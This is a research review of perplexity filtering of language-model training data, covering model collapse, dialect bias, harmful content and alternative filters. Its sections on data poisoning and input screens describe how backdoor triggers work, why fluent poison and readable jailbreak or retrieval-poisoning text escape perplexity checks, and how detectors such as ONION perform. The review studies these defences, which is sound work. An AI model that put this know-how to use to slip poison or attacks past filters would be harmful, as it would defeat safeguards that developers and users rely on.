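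The result depends on what happens to the old data. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, set out the theory for a simple model that fits a normal distribution to its data and then draws new samples from it. If each generation's samples replace the old data, the variance shrinks to zero. If they are added to the old data, earlier work shows that the expected variance settles at a fixed fraction of the original:

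α = sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

Here n is the number of samples added in each generation. With 200 samples, α is 0.992, so almost no variety is lost.

Selection removes this protection. Qiao and colleagues prove that the variance falls to zero if each generation keeps only the samples closest to a fixed target, even when the old data stay in the pool. If the target covers only part of the real distribution, the samples gradually move towards that part. A closeness filter that used Wikipedia to select model-written text over many generations would have a similar structure, though text is far more complicated than a normal distribution.

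The image experiments are less clear than the theorem. After ten rounds on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, random selection covered 0.48 of the real variety. Two existing methods that selected images by comparing them with a partial reference set covered 0.35 and 0.47. On two other image sets, both methods covered more than random selection did.

Selection by preference has a similar effect. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, model users who generate many images and publish the one they like best. With many candidates to choose from, the next model's distribution is

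pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · e^r(x) / E[e^r]

Here pₜ(x) is the probability that model t produces output x, r(x) is the score used to select outputs, and E is the average over the model's outputs. If r is 0.59 lower for dialect text than for standard text, each round multiplies the ratio of dialect to standard text by 5/9, as in the shrinking-share example. Training only on selected output drives the score to its maximum and removes all lower-scoring outputs.

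Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the drift stays within a limit if every round includes some real data. In the dialect example, suppose that half of each round's text is fresh human writing with 5 per cent dialect, and half is the previous model's output after filtering. The dialect's share then falls but settles near 3.5 per cent instead of vanishing. If the fresh half has to pass the same filter, the share settles near 2 per cent.

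Researchers have not settled how much real data is enough. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that even a small proportion of generated data can cause collapse, while *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) cites work in which even a small reserve of real data stabilised training. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) describes real data as only a partial remedy for the harm of selection, and proposes alternating between conflicting preferences so that no single score decides which data is kept.

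The risk of collapse is lower on the web than in most of these experiments, because the web contains text from people and many models, and older crawls remain available. But some developers now generate pretraining text themselves instead of taking it from the web. *BhashaKritika* applies a perplexity filter to such text, which makes the experiments more relevant to practice. However, it describes only one round of generation and filtering, and collapse takes many.

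### Perplexity as the judge of its own filter

The measurement loop arises when a developer filters out text that a model predicts poorly, then counts better prediction as proof that the filter worked. One developer can complete this loop in an afternoon, without a chain of model generations. Mangosteen's developers chose a minimum document length for their Thai corpus partly because it lowered average perplexity. In the AutoData experiments, an agent used perplexity in nearly all of its programs while searching for the lowest validation loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity on held-out text.

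This practice predates these projects. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) describes developers who defended a filter by citing loss on held-out text samples, without a detailed analysis. It also cites a 2020 result in which models trained on perplexity-filtered web text did worse on some tasks than models trained on unfiltered text. Comparing losses alone could have missed this difference.

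Agreement between two filters can mislead in the same way. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) reports that a quality classifier and a KenLM perplexity model agreed strongly on which documents were good or bad, and takes this as a sign that such filters reliably remove poor text. That inference is sound only if the two make different mistakes. If both learned from edited prose and reject the same good pages written in a dialect, they will agree on those pages and both be wrong. Such filters also don't always agree. In *AboutMe*, perplexity and a Wikipedia-based classifier ranked topics quite differently.

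This loop is also the easiest to break, because researchers can test the trained model on tasks, as Ankner and colleagues did. Their multiple-choice tests still used perplexity to select the model's answer, but a person had already decided which answer was correct.

### Linked errors in data filters and input screens

A data filter and an input screen can both wrongly reject text from the same group of people. If a filter removes much of a dialect's text, a model trained on the remainder will assign the dialect lower probability. If an operator then uses that model to screen inputs, harmless messages in the dialect are more likely to exceed the perplexity cut-off. The process becomes circular if the developer later trains on user conversations, because the blocked messages will be missing from the new training data.

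A rough calculation shows how strong the link could be. Suppose a dialect word's probability is proportional to the dialect's share of the training text, and a 20-token message contains three such words. Suppose also that the screen would flag 1 per cent of the dialect's harmless messages if no dialect text had been removed, and that the natural log of perplexity is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.7.

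| Dialect's share of training text | Extra bits per dialect word | Rise in perplexity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (no loss) | 0 | 0% | 1% |
| 2.8% | 0.8 | 9% | 1.4% |
| 0.9% | 2.5 | 29% | 2.5% |
| 0.05% | 6.6 | 100% | 9% |

Because surprisal is logarithmic, losing almost half of the dialect's share of the training data has little effect on the screen, but losing nearly all of it has a large effect. The link between the filter and the screen therefore matters most for small varieties that a strict filter almost eliminates. A neural model may need fewer examples than this calculation assumes, since it can learn a spelling or construction from similar ones.

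The evidence for the link is indirect. Some filters remove dialect text at a higher rate, and models give higher perplexity to African American Language than to matched text in White Mainstream English. But the dialect may be improbable because the crawl contained little of it even before filtering. Jain and colleagues did not test how a reference model's training data affects false alarms, and Ankner and colleagues did not use their models to screen messages. A direct test would train one reference model on a filtered crawl and another on the same crawl unfiltered, set their cut-offs to flag the same share of standard English, and compare how often each flags harmless messages in the dialect.

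The link also depends on which model the operator chooses. Jain and colleagues had each protected model score its own inputs, so any gap in a model's training text would directly affect how it screens inputs. NVIDIA's checks use GPT-2, which OpenAI trained before CCNet existed, so CCNet's filter cannot be the reason if GPT-2 also assigns low probability to the same dialects.

Both kinds of filter can also wrongly accept the same text. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) tested a GPT-2 perplexity filter on documents that attackers had rewritten to influence AI search results. The filter flagged 15 of the 616 attack documents (2.4 per cent) and 252 of the 5,544 harmless ones (4.5 per cent). Before filtering, 345 attack documents ranked among the top five results for their queries. The filter removed eight of these, but four other attack documents moved into the top five to replace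 documents it had discarded.

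## Does perplexity filtering make a model safer?

Perplexity filtering protects a model mainly against harmful text that looks unusual. It can remove most of the sexual content in web text and detect crude tampering with training data, but it misses most hate speech and most tampering that leaves the text readable. It may also harm speakers of dialects whose text it removes, though the evidence for this is indirect.

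### Hate speech and sexual content in filtered web text

Because perplexity measures neither harm nor truth, fluent abuse and textbook-style misinformation can score as normal text. Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, measured how much abusive and sexual text a perplexity filter would remove from 5.8 million Common Crawl pages. They scored the pages by closeness to Wikipedia, as CCNet does, and divided them into three equal groups. They then looked for sexual content with a word list, and for hate speech with another word list and two detectors, HateSonar and DELIMIT:

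| Content | All pages | Lowest-perplexity third | Highest-perplexity third | Share of flagged pages in the highest third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual, 10 or more listed terms | 0.73% | 0.08% | 1.98% | 90% |
| Sexual, 3 or more listed terms | 1.36% | 0.42% | 3.11% | 76% |
| Hate speech, 3 or more listed terms | 6.38% | 6.19% | 8.26% | 43% |
| Hate speech, HateSonar | 4.02% | 3.47% | 5.09% | 42% |
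| Hate speech, DELIMIT | 5.24% | 5.77% | 5.66% | 36% |

The last column can be calculated from the others, since each group holds a third of the pages. Deleting a third of the pages at random would remove about 33 per cent of any kind of content. Deleting the highest-perplexity third would remove nine-tenths of the most explicit pages, but not much more hate speech than random deletion would. By DELIMIT's count, hate speech was slightly more common in the pages closest to Wikipedia than in those furthest from it.

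The kinds of pages flagged help explain the difference. HateSonar flagged debates about racial supremacy and racially charged conspiracy theories, which people often write in full sentences. Pages with many sexual terms may consist largely of keywords and captions, which don't resemble encyclopedia text. The detectors are imperfect. DELIMIT, for example, flagged many adult pages that mentioned violence against ethnic groups. But all three methods suggest that the filter would keep more than half of the hate speech.

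### A reference model trained on harmful pages

Jansen, Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexed by Quality*, reversed the usual test. They trained an n-gram model on harmful text, so that low perplexity became the reason to remove a page:

- Usual filter: remove x if PPL(x) under a model of good text > T
- Reversed filter: remove x if PPL(x) under a model of harmful text < T

The training text was 23,702 English pages tagged as adult content in the OSCAR web corpus. On a test set of harmful and harmless documents, the best cut-off, 13.51, gave an F1 score of 99 per cent. Unlike F2, F1 gives precision and recall equal weight.

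Jansen and colleagues tested the filter on two OSCAR files of about a gigabyte each, and it did much worse on the one they had not used before. It caught 4 of the 31 pages already tagged as adult in that file, compared with all 28 in the file that had supplied some of the training pages.

The test set was probably too easy. Its harmless documents came from Pile collections such as Wikipedia, video subtitles and company emails, so the model could do well just by distinguishing web pages from other kinds of text. Almost all the harmful test pages also scored below 13.51, which is very low for an n-gram model on text outside its training data. These pages may have repeated phrases from the training pages, since both sets came from the same early part of the corpus. The researchers also suspect that the model learned only the kinds of adult content found in that part.

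The filter also flagged 1,225 untagged pages in the unfamiliar file. The researchers counted these as newly found harmful text but do not report checking them by hand. They preferred the method partly because it flagged a more plausible share of pages, although a plausible share does not show that it flagged the right ones. It flagged about 1 per cent of a gigabyte of OSCAR, while a fastText classifier trained on adult pages and the Pile flagged an implausible 65 per cent.

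Reversing the test removes the assumption that improbable text is bad, but the filter then catches only harm that resembles its examples. A model trained on adult pages won't necessarily flag a racist essay or false medical advice.

### Quality filters, toxicity filters and toxic output

The amount of harmful text in a corpus matters less than what a model learns from it. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently selected text. One filter was a quality classifier that favoured text similar to Wikipedia, books and a few chosen websites. Another removed text that Perspective API, a service for scoring online comments, rated as likely to be profane, insulting or threatening. The two filters had opposite effects:

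| Text removed | Toxic output | Ability to recognise toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low quality | Rose | Improved | Improved on average |
| High toxicity | Fell | Worsened | Mostly worsened |

A developer who wants a model that seldom insults people may therefore get one that is worse at spotting insults, which is a drawback if the model will moderate a forum. The models that recognised toxicity best were trained after the researchers had removed the *least* toxic documents from the data.

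Quality filtering may have raised toxic output partly because well-written text is often offensive. In the Pile, books had high quality scores but also more profanity and sexual content than average. Leaving books out lowered Longpre and colleagues' combined measure of toxic output by 6.2 per cent, while leaving Wikipedia out raised it by 4.2 per cent. This explanation is incomplete, because removing the highest-quality text also increased toxic output.

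The experiment used a quality classifier, not a perplexity filter, so it doesn't show that a perplexity filter would make a model more toxic. It is good evidence that "high quality" text can be harmful. The benefit of toxicity filtering may also be overstated, because Perspective API was used both to select the text to remove and to help score the models' output.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested seven filters on Common Crawl text that mentioned people in Wikidata, a public database. A list of offensive words removed 4.2 per cent of the text mentioning Western women and 2.3 per cent of the text mentioning Western men. A quality classifier based partly on Wikipedia removed far more, and it removed more of the text mentioning Western men (15.1 per cent) than Western women (12.7 per cent). None of the filters used perplexity, so the study does not show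 how perplexity filtering affects these groups. It does show that a filter meant to reduce harm can make mentions of some groups less common in the training data.

### How deleting a word can reveal poison

Attackers sometimes add harmful text to a training set to change how the model behaves, which is called data poisoning. A common aim is to create a backdoor, which makes the model behave normally until an input contains a certain trigger. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a trigger in text can be a token, a sentence or a writing style.

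A trigger that interrupts a sentence raises its perplexity. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, used this to find suspicious words. Their method deletes each word in turn and measures how far perplexity falls:

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

Here p₀ is the perplexity of the whole sentence under GPT-2, and pᵢ is its perplexity without word i. Suppose a film review has a perplexity of 400. Removing a stray pair of letters lowers it to 150, while removing the word "film" lowers it only to 390, so the letters score 250 and "film" scores 10. With a cut-off of 100, ONION would remove the letters and keep "film".

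Qi and colleagues designed ONION mainly to clean the inputs of a model that might already contain a backdoor. They tested it on older text classifiers, including BERT, against five kinds of attack. On average, ONION cut the attacks' success rate by 56 percentage points and accuracy on normal text by about 1 point. In one attack on BERT, the backdoor worked every time ONION missed the trigger and 18 per cent of the time when ONION removed it.

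ONION also removed at least one word, usually a rare one, from 29 per cent of the harmless film-review sentences. The mistakes hardly affected judgements of whether a review was positive, but the same method could delete "finna" or an unfamiliar surname from a message where the word matters.

The researchers then used ONION to clean the data before training BERT on it. This cut the success rate of rare-word triggers from 100 per cent to about 13 per cent. When the trigger was a whole sentence, the rate fell by only 3 percentage points. ONION removes words one at a time, so parts of the sentence remained that BERT could learn to respond to.

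### Later detection studies

A backdoor trigger usually appears in many poisoned examples, which together provide more information about it than any single text. *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this to detect poisoned code. ONION had worked badly on code because deleting an ordinary token often lowers perplexity too. In one example, it flagged several normal tokens but none of the tokens in the actual trigger.

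KillBadCode adds up how much deleting each token changes perplexity across the whole dataset. Deleting an ordinary token may lower perplexity in some snippets and raise it in others, so the effects tend to cancel out. Deleting a trigger that does not fit its surroundings has a more consistent effect. KillBadCode removes every snippet that contains a token it identifies this way. Across 20 combinations of attack and task, it caught all the poisoned samples, with an average false positive rate of 8.3 per cent.

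This is the best result for perplexity against poisoning in these studies, and it needed only a small n-gram model trained on a few clean snippets. But the method works only if triggers recur and disturb the code around them. At the same false positive rate, filtering a million harmless snippets would discard 83,000 of them.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, tested ONION on data for fine-tuning Llama 2. It flagged every example with a rare-word trigger, but also between 59 and 85 per cent of the clean examples. These false positives are largely due to the cut-off, which Chen and colleagues set at zero, whereas Qi and colleagues had tuned it on clean text. At zero, ONION flags an example if deleting any single word lowers its perplexity even slightly. A higher cut-off would flag fewer clean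 examples but might miss some poisoned ones.

Tuning would not help much against triggers made of ordinary words or sentence structures. Chen and colleagues call ONION ineffective against these triggers, and their own method checks the answers in the training data instead. It compares each answer with a reference model's answer, then groups the suspicious ones by wording, since poisoned examples often share the same malicious output. In the main tests it caught at least 95.9 per cent of poisoned examples of every type, with a false positive rate that rounded to zero, but it removed up to 9.4 per cent of the examples from datasets with no poison.

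### Why fluent poison does not stand out

Perplexity measures how improbable the wording of a single text is. A poisoned example can be dangerous because it teaches a model to connect an ordinary-looking input with a harmful response. Both can be fluent and contain no improbable words, and the pattern may not be apparent from one example alone.

*Thought-Transfer* (2026) compared perplexity scores for 100 poisoned and 100 clean examples of written reasoning, and found that a cut-off removing 15 per cent of the poisoned examples also removed 18 per cent of the clean ones. Deleting examples at random would work about as well. At the rates in the paper, filtering a million clean examples and 100 poisoned ones would remove 180,000 clean examples and leave 85 poisoned ones.

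In the experiments of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), an attack's success depended on the absolute number of poisoned documents the model was trained on. A filter can therefore remove a large share of the poison and still fail if enough poisoned documents remain. Even an imperfect filter could prevent a small attack, though, if it can detect that kind of poison and leaves fewer poisoned documents than the attack needs.

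### Prejudice and poorer service for dialect speakers

A model can also be unsafe because it treats some users badly. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, with questions in several varieties of English. Rufus gave lower-quality answers to questions in minoritised dialects, and typing errors made the difference worse. They could only send questions and read the replies, so the audit can't show which part of the system causes the difference.

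Harvey and colleagues review two studies from 2024 that found harms in the language models themselves. Hofmann and colleagues gave five models tweets in African American Language (AAL) and versions of them in standard American English, and asked the models to judge the writers. The models associated AAL with more negative adjectives, less prestigious jobs and greater criminality. Fleisig and colleagues had native speakers of several varieties of English assess replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The replies to minoritised dialects contained more stereotyping, demeaning content and condescension.

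The first of these results may partly reflect differences other than dialect. Paid workers wrote the standard versions of the tweets, following instructions to fix punctuation, expand acronyms and remove emoticons. Some also removed swear words they should have kept, and in over 10 per cent of pairs the AAL tweet contained more of the common swear words than its translation. A model might judge a writer harshly for swearing or informality. Harvey and colleagues think ordinary tweets in other varieties would make a fairer comparison, and wrote new questions for their own audit.

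Safety tools can also misclassify dialect. In *Not Safe for All*, one classifier misclassified harmless prompts in Chicano English. If a developer used a tool with that bias to clean training data, it would remove harmless dialect text as toxic. A perplexity filter could also remove such text because its wording is improbable.

None of these studies tests whether filtering caused the harms, since none compares models that differ only in how their developers filtered the training text. Harvey and colleagues cite research showing that filters disproportionately remove text by or about minorities, and say this can limit a model's ability to understand their dialects. That hypothesis is reasonable, but a dialect may also be scarce in the training text because the crawl contained little of it, and a model can learn prejudice from what other people write about the dialect's speakers.

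Three of the five models in Hofmann and colleagues' study of dialect prejudice were GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, which Longpre and colleagues list as trained on text that developers had cleaned with simple rules. A model can therefore acquire dialect prejudice without a trained quality filter. A perplexity filter could still make that prejudice worse, for example by removing what AAL speakers write while keeping formal articles that disparage them. Testing this would require training two otherwise identical models, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, then comparing their judgements of the same writers.

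### When a passed test gives false assurance

A screen's overall detection rate depends on the mix of attacks in the test. Alon and Kamfonas's classifier caught nearly all the optimised prompts but none of the human-written ones, so its overall score would collapse if the mix changed:

| Test set | Optimised prompts | Human-written prompts | Overall detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 359 | 23 | 93% |
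| With the proportions reversed | 23 | 359 | 6% |

Both rows use the same classifier. An operator who saw only the 93 per cent figure might conclude that the product was well protected, but anyone who can write a persuasive paragraph could get past this check.

The same problem affects defences for retrieved documents. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes a filter that splits each document in two and flags it if the difference in perplexity between the parts falls outside the range found in clean text. The design relies on poisoned text often being incoherent, so a test on incoherent poison would tend to confirm that it works. In *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025), Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested a simpler perplexity filter on both kinds of poison. It detected insertions that a program had optimised token by token but could not distinguish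 readable poisoned documents from harmless ones.

False assurance does the most damage when it leads someone to remove another safeguard. Suppose a perplexity screen stops all unreadable attacks and no readable ones, while a slower check stops 80 per cent of each kind. If a tenth of attacks are unreadable, the two together stop 82 per cent of all attacks. An operator who drops the slower check after seeing the screen stop every unreadable attack would stop only 10 per cent.

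A model can score well on ordinary benchmarks even if its training data was poisoned. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment in which Alber and colleagues added medical misinformation to a training dataset, making up 0.001 per cent of the data. Harmful responses to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8 per cent, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. If the misinformation was fluent, a perplexity filter would probably not have removed it.

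Developers' descriptions of a filter can make it hard to tell what it protects against. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and related datasets, and found that recent ones tend to describe filtering only in general terms. They quote the 2024 report on Google's Gemma models, in which the developers say they used rules and classifiers "to remove harmful or low-quality content". A reader cannot tell from that phrase how much of the effort went into finding harmful text rather than badly written text.

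## What could replace or repair a single perplexity cut-off?

Some remedies keep perplexity but change the rule for accepting or rejecting text based on its score, while others change the reference model or use a different score. Someone still has to decide what counts as good text, but the remedies differ in where that decision is made, and some make it easier to check.

### Sampling instead of cutting

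Sampling, unlike a hard cut-off, gives every page some chance of staying in the corpus, and only the size of the chance depends on perplexity. In *BERTIN* (2022), de la Rosa, Ponferrada and colleagues used this method to train a Spanish model on a small budget. They had 416 million Spanish web documents, wanted about 50 million, and scored them with a 5-gram model of Spanish Wikipedia. One version of their method keeps document x with probability

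p(x) = α · exp( −(1/β) · ((PPL(x) − M) / M)² )

Here M is the median perplexity, α sets how much text stays, and β sets how quickly a document's chance of being kept falls as its perplexity moves away from the median. If β is 1, a document at twice the median has 37 per cent of the median document's chance, and one at three times the median has 2 per cent. A second version uses one fixed rate for each quarter of the distribution, so the chance stops falling above the third quartile.

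The researchers trained a model on each sample and on a random sample of the same size, then fine-tuned all three. These are the scores after the main stage of training, on short sequences:

| Sampling method | Finding names | Recognising paraphrases | Judging whether one sentence follows from another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 86.38 | 88.00 | 77.95 |
| Steps | 87.49 | 86.85 | 77.63 |
| Smooth curve | 87.79 | 88.75 | 78.43 |

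The smooth curve beat random sampling by 0.5 to 1.4 points on these tasks and lost by less than 0.1 on a fourth. The gap was much larger after further training on longer sequences, when the smooth-curve model predicted hidden words with 68.73 per cent accuracy and the random-sampling model with 59.07 per cent. But de la Rosa and colleagues had restarted the optimiser, the program that adjusts the model's parameters, for only one of the models, and they suspect this caused the random-sampling model's drop.

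If the developer samples documents instead of applying a hard cut-off, and records each document's chance of selection, later users can estimate what the original pool contained. They can do this by giving a document that had a 2 per cent chance fifty times the weight of one that was certain to stay. Weighting can't recover text removed by a hard cut-off, because that text had no chance of selection.

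But the reference model is still the same, so text unlike Wikipedia remains scarce. The finished Spanish model also favoured the vocabulary of Spain. It ranked "coche" above the Latin American "carro" for "car", and completed a sentence about catching a bus with "coger", which is a sexual term in much of Latin America. The researchers do not compare the sampling methods on this test, so this preference could equally come from the original web text.

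### Separate cut-offs and quotas

Using separate cut-offs for different kinds of text avoids holding one kind to a limit chosen for another. CCNet set them by language, and *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* describes setting them by source. The Lucie developers removed scanned pages with a perplexity above 2,310 from American Stories, a collection of old newspapers, and above 1,500 from Eurovoc, a collection of European Union documents. A limit of 1,500 for both would have removed newspaper pages that the developers considered readable.

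A quota by register works in a similar way. Suppose forum posts score one standard deviation worse than articles, and posts in one dialect score one standard deviation worse than other forum posts. A single cut-off that keeps half of the articles keeps 16 per cent of ordinary forum posts and 2 per cent of the dialect posts. If the developer instead keeps the best half of each register, about 16 per cent of the dialect posts remain, provided they are a small part of the forum text. The quota helps the dialect a great deal, but it still removes a larger share of dialect posts than of other forum posts.

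The best evidence on choosing text by register comes from Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens from either a single register or an equal mixture of registers. A model trained on unfiltered text beat every model trained on just one of the nine main registers. A model trained on a mixture of instructions, descriptions and opinion scored higher still, and also beat one trained on FineWeb, a widely used filtered corpus. Adding discussion forums and then spoken language to the mixture lowered the average score.

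This may be only weak evidence against quotas for the registers in which people write dialect, because the test used far more of this text than a proportional quota would. Spoken language is roughly 1 per cent of the text in the nine main registers but made up a seventh of the last mixture. The benchmarks also test only school science, general knowledge and everyday reasoning. Myntti and colleagues point out that none measures the poetic abilities one would expect from training on lyrics. Nor do the benchmarks test whether a model understands people who write as they speak.

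A quota also needs reliable labels, and these are hardest to get for small varieties. If a variety makes up 0.1 per cent of pages, and a classifier finds 90 per cent of it but also wrongly assigns 1 per cent of all other pages to it, only about 8 per cent of the pages selected for the quota will be in that variety. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a web corpus in many languages, reports this problem for small languages that are closely related to a large one. Its developers filtered the selected pages again with lists of distinctive words.

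### Paired models of good and bad text

A model trained only on good text has no examples of what the developer wants to remove, so politely written advertising can score well. Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KenLM*, a paper at the ACL conference, add a second n-gram model trained on bad text:

score(x) = α · z_good(x) − (1 − α) · z_bad(x)

Each z is the text's perplexity under one model, measured in standard deviations from that model's average, and α is 0.7. The filter keeps the text with the lowest scores, which is probable under the good model and improbable under the bad one. The good model was trained on scientific papers and synthetic textbooks, and the bad model on a million tweets and about 776,000 spam messages. This score resembles Moore and Lewis's difference, except that their second model was trained on a random sample of the pool.

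The test used 211 million web pages that already had educational scores from another classifier. Kim and colleagues kept the best 30 per cent by each method and counted how many of the pages with high educational scores survived:

| Filter | Share of educational pages kept |
|---|---|
| N-gram model of Wikipedia | 55.3% |
| N-gram model of papers and textbooks | 70.6% |
| fastText classifier, same good and bad text | 74.6% |
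| Paired n-gram models | 81.9% |

The second model raised the cost of scoring all the pages from $1.42 to $2.50. The test shows that the filter cheaply imitates the educational classifier. It doesn't show whether the filter improves a language model, because the researchers did not train one on the filtered pages.

Counting tweets as bad text probably worsens the loss of informal writing. Suppose that a technical manual and a chatty page in African American Language (AAL) both have a z_good of +1. The manual is unlike a tweet and has a z_bad of +1, so its score is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The chatty page resembles a tweet and has a z_bad of −1, so its score is 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0. The good model alone would score them equally, but the pair also penalises the chatty page for resembling a tweet. Kim and colleagues include a harmless, affectionate anecdote about a girl called Sydney among their examples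 of successful removals.

The effect on dialect is less certain. Some of the tweets came from collections about the stock market and from the accounts of Donald Trump and Elon Musk, so the bad model may have been trained on little AAL. If so, it would penalise AAL for its informality but not for its distinctive words. In either case, the published test could not detect a loss of AAL pages. Deas and colleagues detected almost no AAL in FineWeb-Edu, a corpus selected by educational score, so a filter could discard every page in AAL and still keep nearly all the "good" pages.

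As a precaution, a developer can leave tweets out of the bad text and still get nearly all the measured benefit. Averaged over the two cut-offs that Kim and colleagues tried, recall was 88.2 per cent with spam alone as the bad text and 89.2 per cent with spam and tweets.

### Perplexity correlations

Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, use many models instead of one, and do not treat low perplexity as good in itself. They look for websites that good models predict better than bad models do. They took 90 public models, measured each one's loss on pages from 9,841 web domains, and compared the losses with the models' errors on a benchmark. For domain j, the coefficient is

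γⱼ = Σ sign(yₖ − yₗ) · (rankⱼ(k) − rankⱼ(l))

The sum runs over pairs of models k and l. Here y is a model's error on the benchmark, and rankⱼ is its position when the models are sorted by loss on domain j, from lowest to highest. A small example with three models, counting each pair once, shows how it works:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark error | 20% | 30% | 40% | |
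| Rank on a science site | 1 | 2 | 3 | +4 |
| Rank on a shopping site | 3 | 1 | 2 | −2 |

The best model also predicts the science site best, so that site has a high coefficient. The method takes all the text from the domain with the highest coefficient, then from the next, until it has enough. A fastText classifier trained on the chosen domains can then select individual pages.

Perplexity correlations had an average rank of 1.75 among seven alternatives, where 1 is best, in the first tests, which used models of 160 million parameters and eight benchmarks. The quality classifier from *DataComp-LM* averaged 3.75 with its usual English filter and 1.375 when the researchers matched the language filter to each benchmark by hand. In later tests on unfiltered web text, with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, perplexity correlations beat that classifier on average across 22 benchmarks, and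 the advantage grew with model size.

The method brought no benefit on a pool that others had already filtered heavily. The coefficients there ranged only from 0.23 to 0.33, compared with −0.07 to 0.32 on the unfiltered pool. A developer can therefore see before training that little is left to select.

Under this method, the benchmark determines what counts as good text. When Thrush and colleagues used French, German, Italian and Spanish versions of a word-prediction test, the selection shifted to suit each language. A benchmark in AAL might shift the selection toward the dialect, but Deas and colleagues note that the benchmarks that guide model development are unlikely to contain AAL. The method also needs models that differ in how well they handle the dialect. It gives no coefficient to sites with fewer than 25 pages in the sample, which would exclude many personal blogs.

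### Token frequencies

The filter that Seo and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026 needs no language model. It counts how often each token occurs in the corpus and computes two numbers for each document:

μ(x) = average of log p(t)  and  σ(x) = standard deviation of p(t)

Here t runs over the document's tokens, and p(t) is a token's share of all tokens in the corpus. Ordinary prose mixes frequent words such as "the" and "is" with rarer ones such as "president" in fairly steady proportions, so most documents have similar μ and σ. The filter discards the documents furthest from the median on either measure. A page of line breaks has an extreme μ, and a list of nouns without grammar tends to have an extreme σ.

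Seo and colleagues selected half of a 6-billion-token sample of Dolma by several methods and trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the results:

| Filter | Time to select | Average of 20 tasks | Symbolic problem solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.78 | 13.22 |
| fastText classifier | 3.6 hours | 7.09 | 11.93 |
| Perplexity, extremes removed | 216 GPU-hours | 8.22 | 7.91 |
| Token frequency | 0.25 hours | 9.20 | 11.13 |

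The paper reports that the filter cuts processing time by a factor of more than 1,000. The published times give a factor of about 860, and they compare GPU hours with elapsed time on 40 ordinary processors. Training the reference model, which a developer could reuse, accounts for 160 of the 216 GPU hours. The saving is still very large, and the filter also preserved more of the ability to handle code and mathematics. The training runs were short, at about 6 billion tokens, so the ranking is less certain at the scale of a commercial model.

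The method is attractive for dialects because it ignores word order, so it cannot penalise "he be driving" for putting common words in an unusual sequence. For the same reason, it cannot distinguish a sentence from the same words shuffled. It also tolerates rare words fairly well. When the researchers inserted seven invented terms into typical blocks of 512 tokens, 98 per cent of the blocks stayed within the middle half of the distribution. With nine terms, 67 per cent did. A long page with a few dialect spellings should therefore pass, but a short comment full of them might not.

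Languages that are rare in the corpus do badly. The researchers mixed other languages into English text and counted how much of each fell in the most extreme 10 per cent. When Chinese amounted to 1 per cent of the English text, nearly all of it did. For Turkish, the figures were:

| Turkish text relative to English | Turkish text among the outliers |
|---|---|
| 1% | 50% |
| 5% | 28% |
| 20% | 20% |
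| 100% | 13% |

Seo and colleagues consider this useful because, they argue, a model cannot learn a language from a handful of pages, so those pages are no better than noise. The argument is weaker for a dialect, which a model can learn partly from a closely related language. A language may also be rare in the corpus only because an earlier filter removed it.

The paper also proposes a repair: adding text of the desired kind when counting tokens. Adding GitHub code only for the counts raised the symbolic score from 11.13 to 12.22 and the overall average from 9.20 to 9.48. A developer could add dialect text in the same way, though the paper doesn't test this.

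### What classifiers and diversity methods treat as good

Quality classifiers beat perplexity in *DataComp-LM*, but they also depend on examples of good and bad text. Seo and colleagues trained one with the same sources of good text as that benchmark's classifier. It gave some well-written news articles a zero probability of being good and gave meaningless strings the top score. The researchers suspect it had learned to recognise the question-and-answer format of its good examples.

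*Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2026) pools examples from many languages because small languages have too few good ones. Its classifier uses numerical representations from a multilingual model, so it can score pages in languages absent from its training examples. A classifier trained only on Nordic languages ranked French pages much as a French classifier did (correlation 0.88), and a French model trained on the pages it selected had slightly better average accuracy.

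This is valuable for a language such as Gujarati, whose Wikipedia is small, but it applies one standard of quality to every language. The good examples are mostly exam questions, instructions and encyclopedia text. The bad ones are random web pages, which Turki and colleagues assume to be mainly "boilerplate, informal prose, or noise". The approach thus treats informal writing as bad text by assumption, as the paired n-gram models do.

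A developer can avoid relying on a single standard by recording several properties of each document. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to label documents in 57 languages with 18 properties, including content type, reasoning depth, commercial bias and the countries concerned. With these labels, a developer could keep conversations that contain little advertising even if their educational value is low. The 4-billion-parameter version needs about 10 GPU-hours per million documents. The labels don't record dialect, and a model might rate text in dialect lower on writing quality, which is one of the 18 properties.

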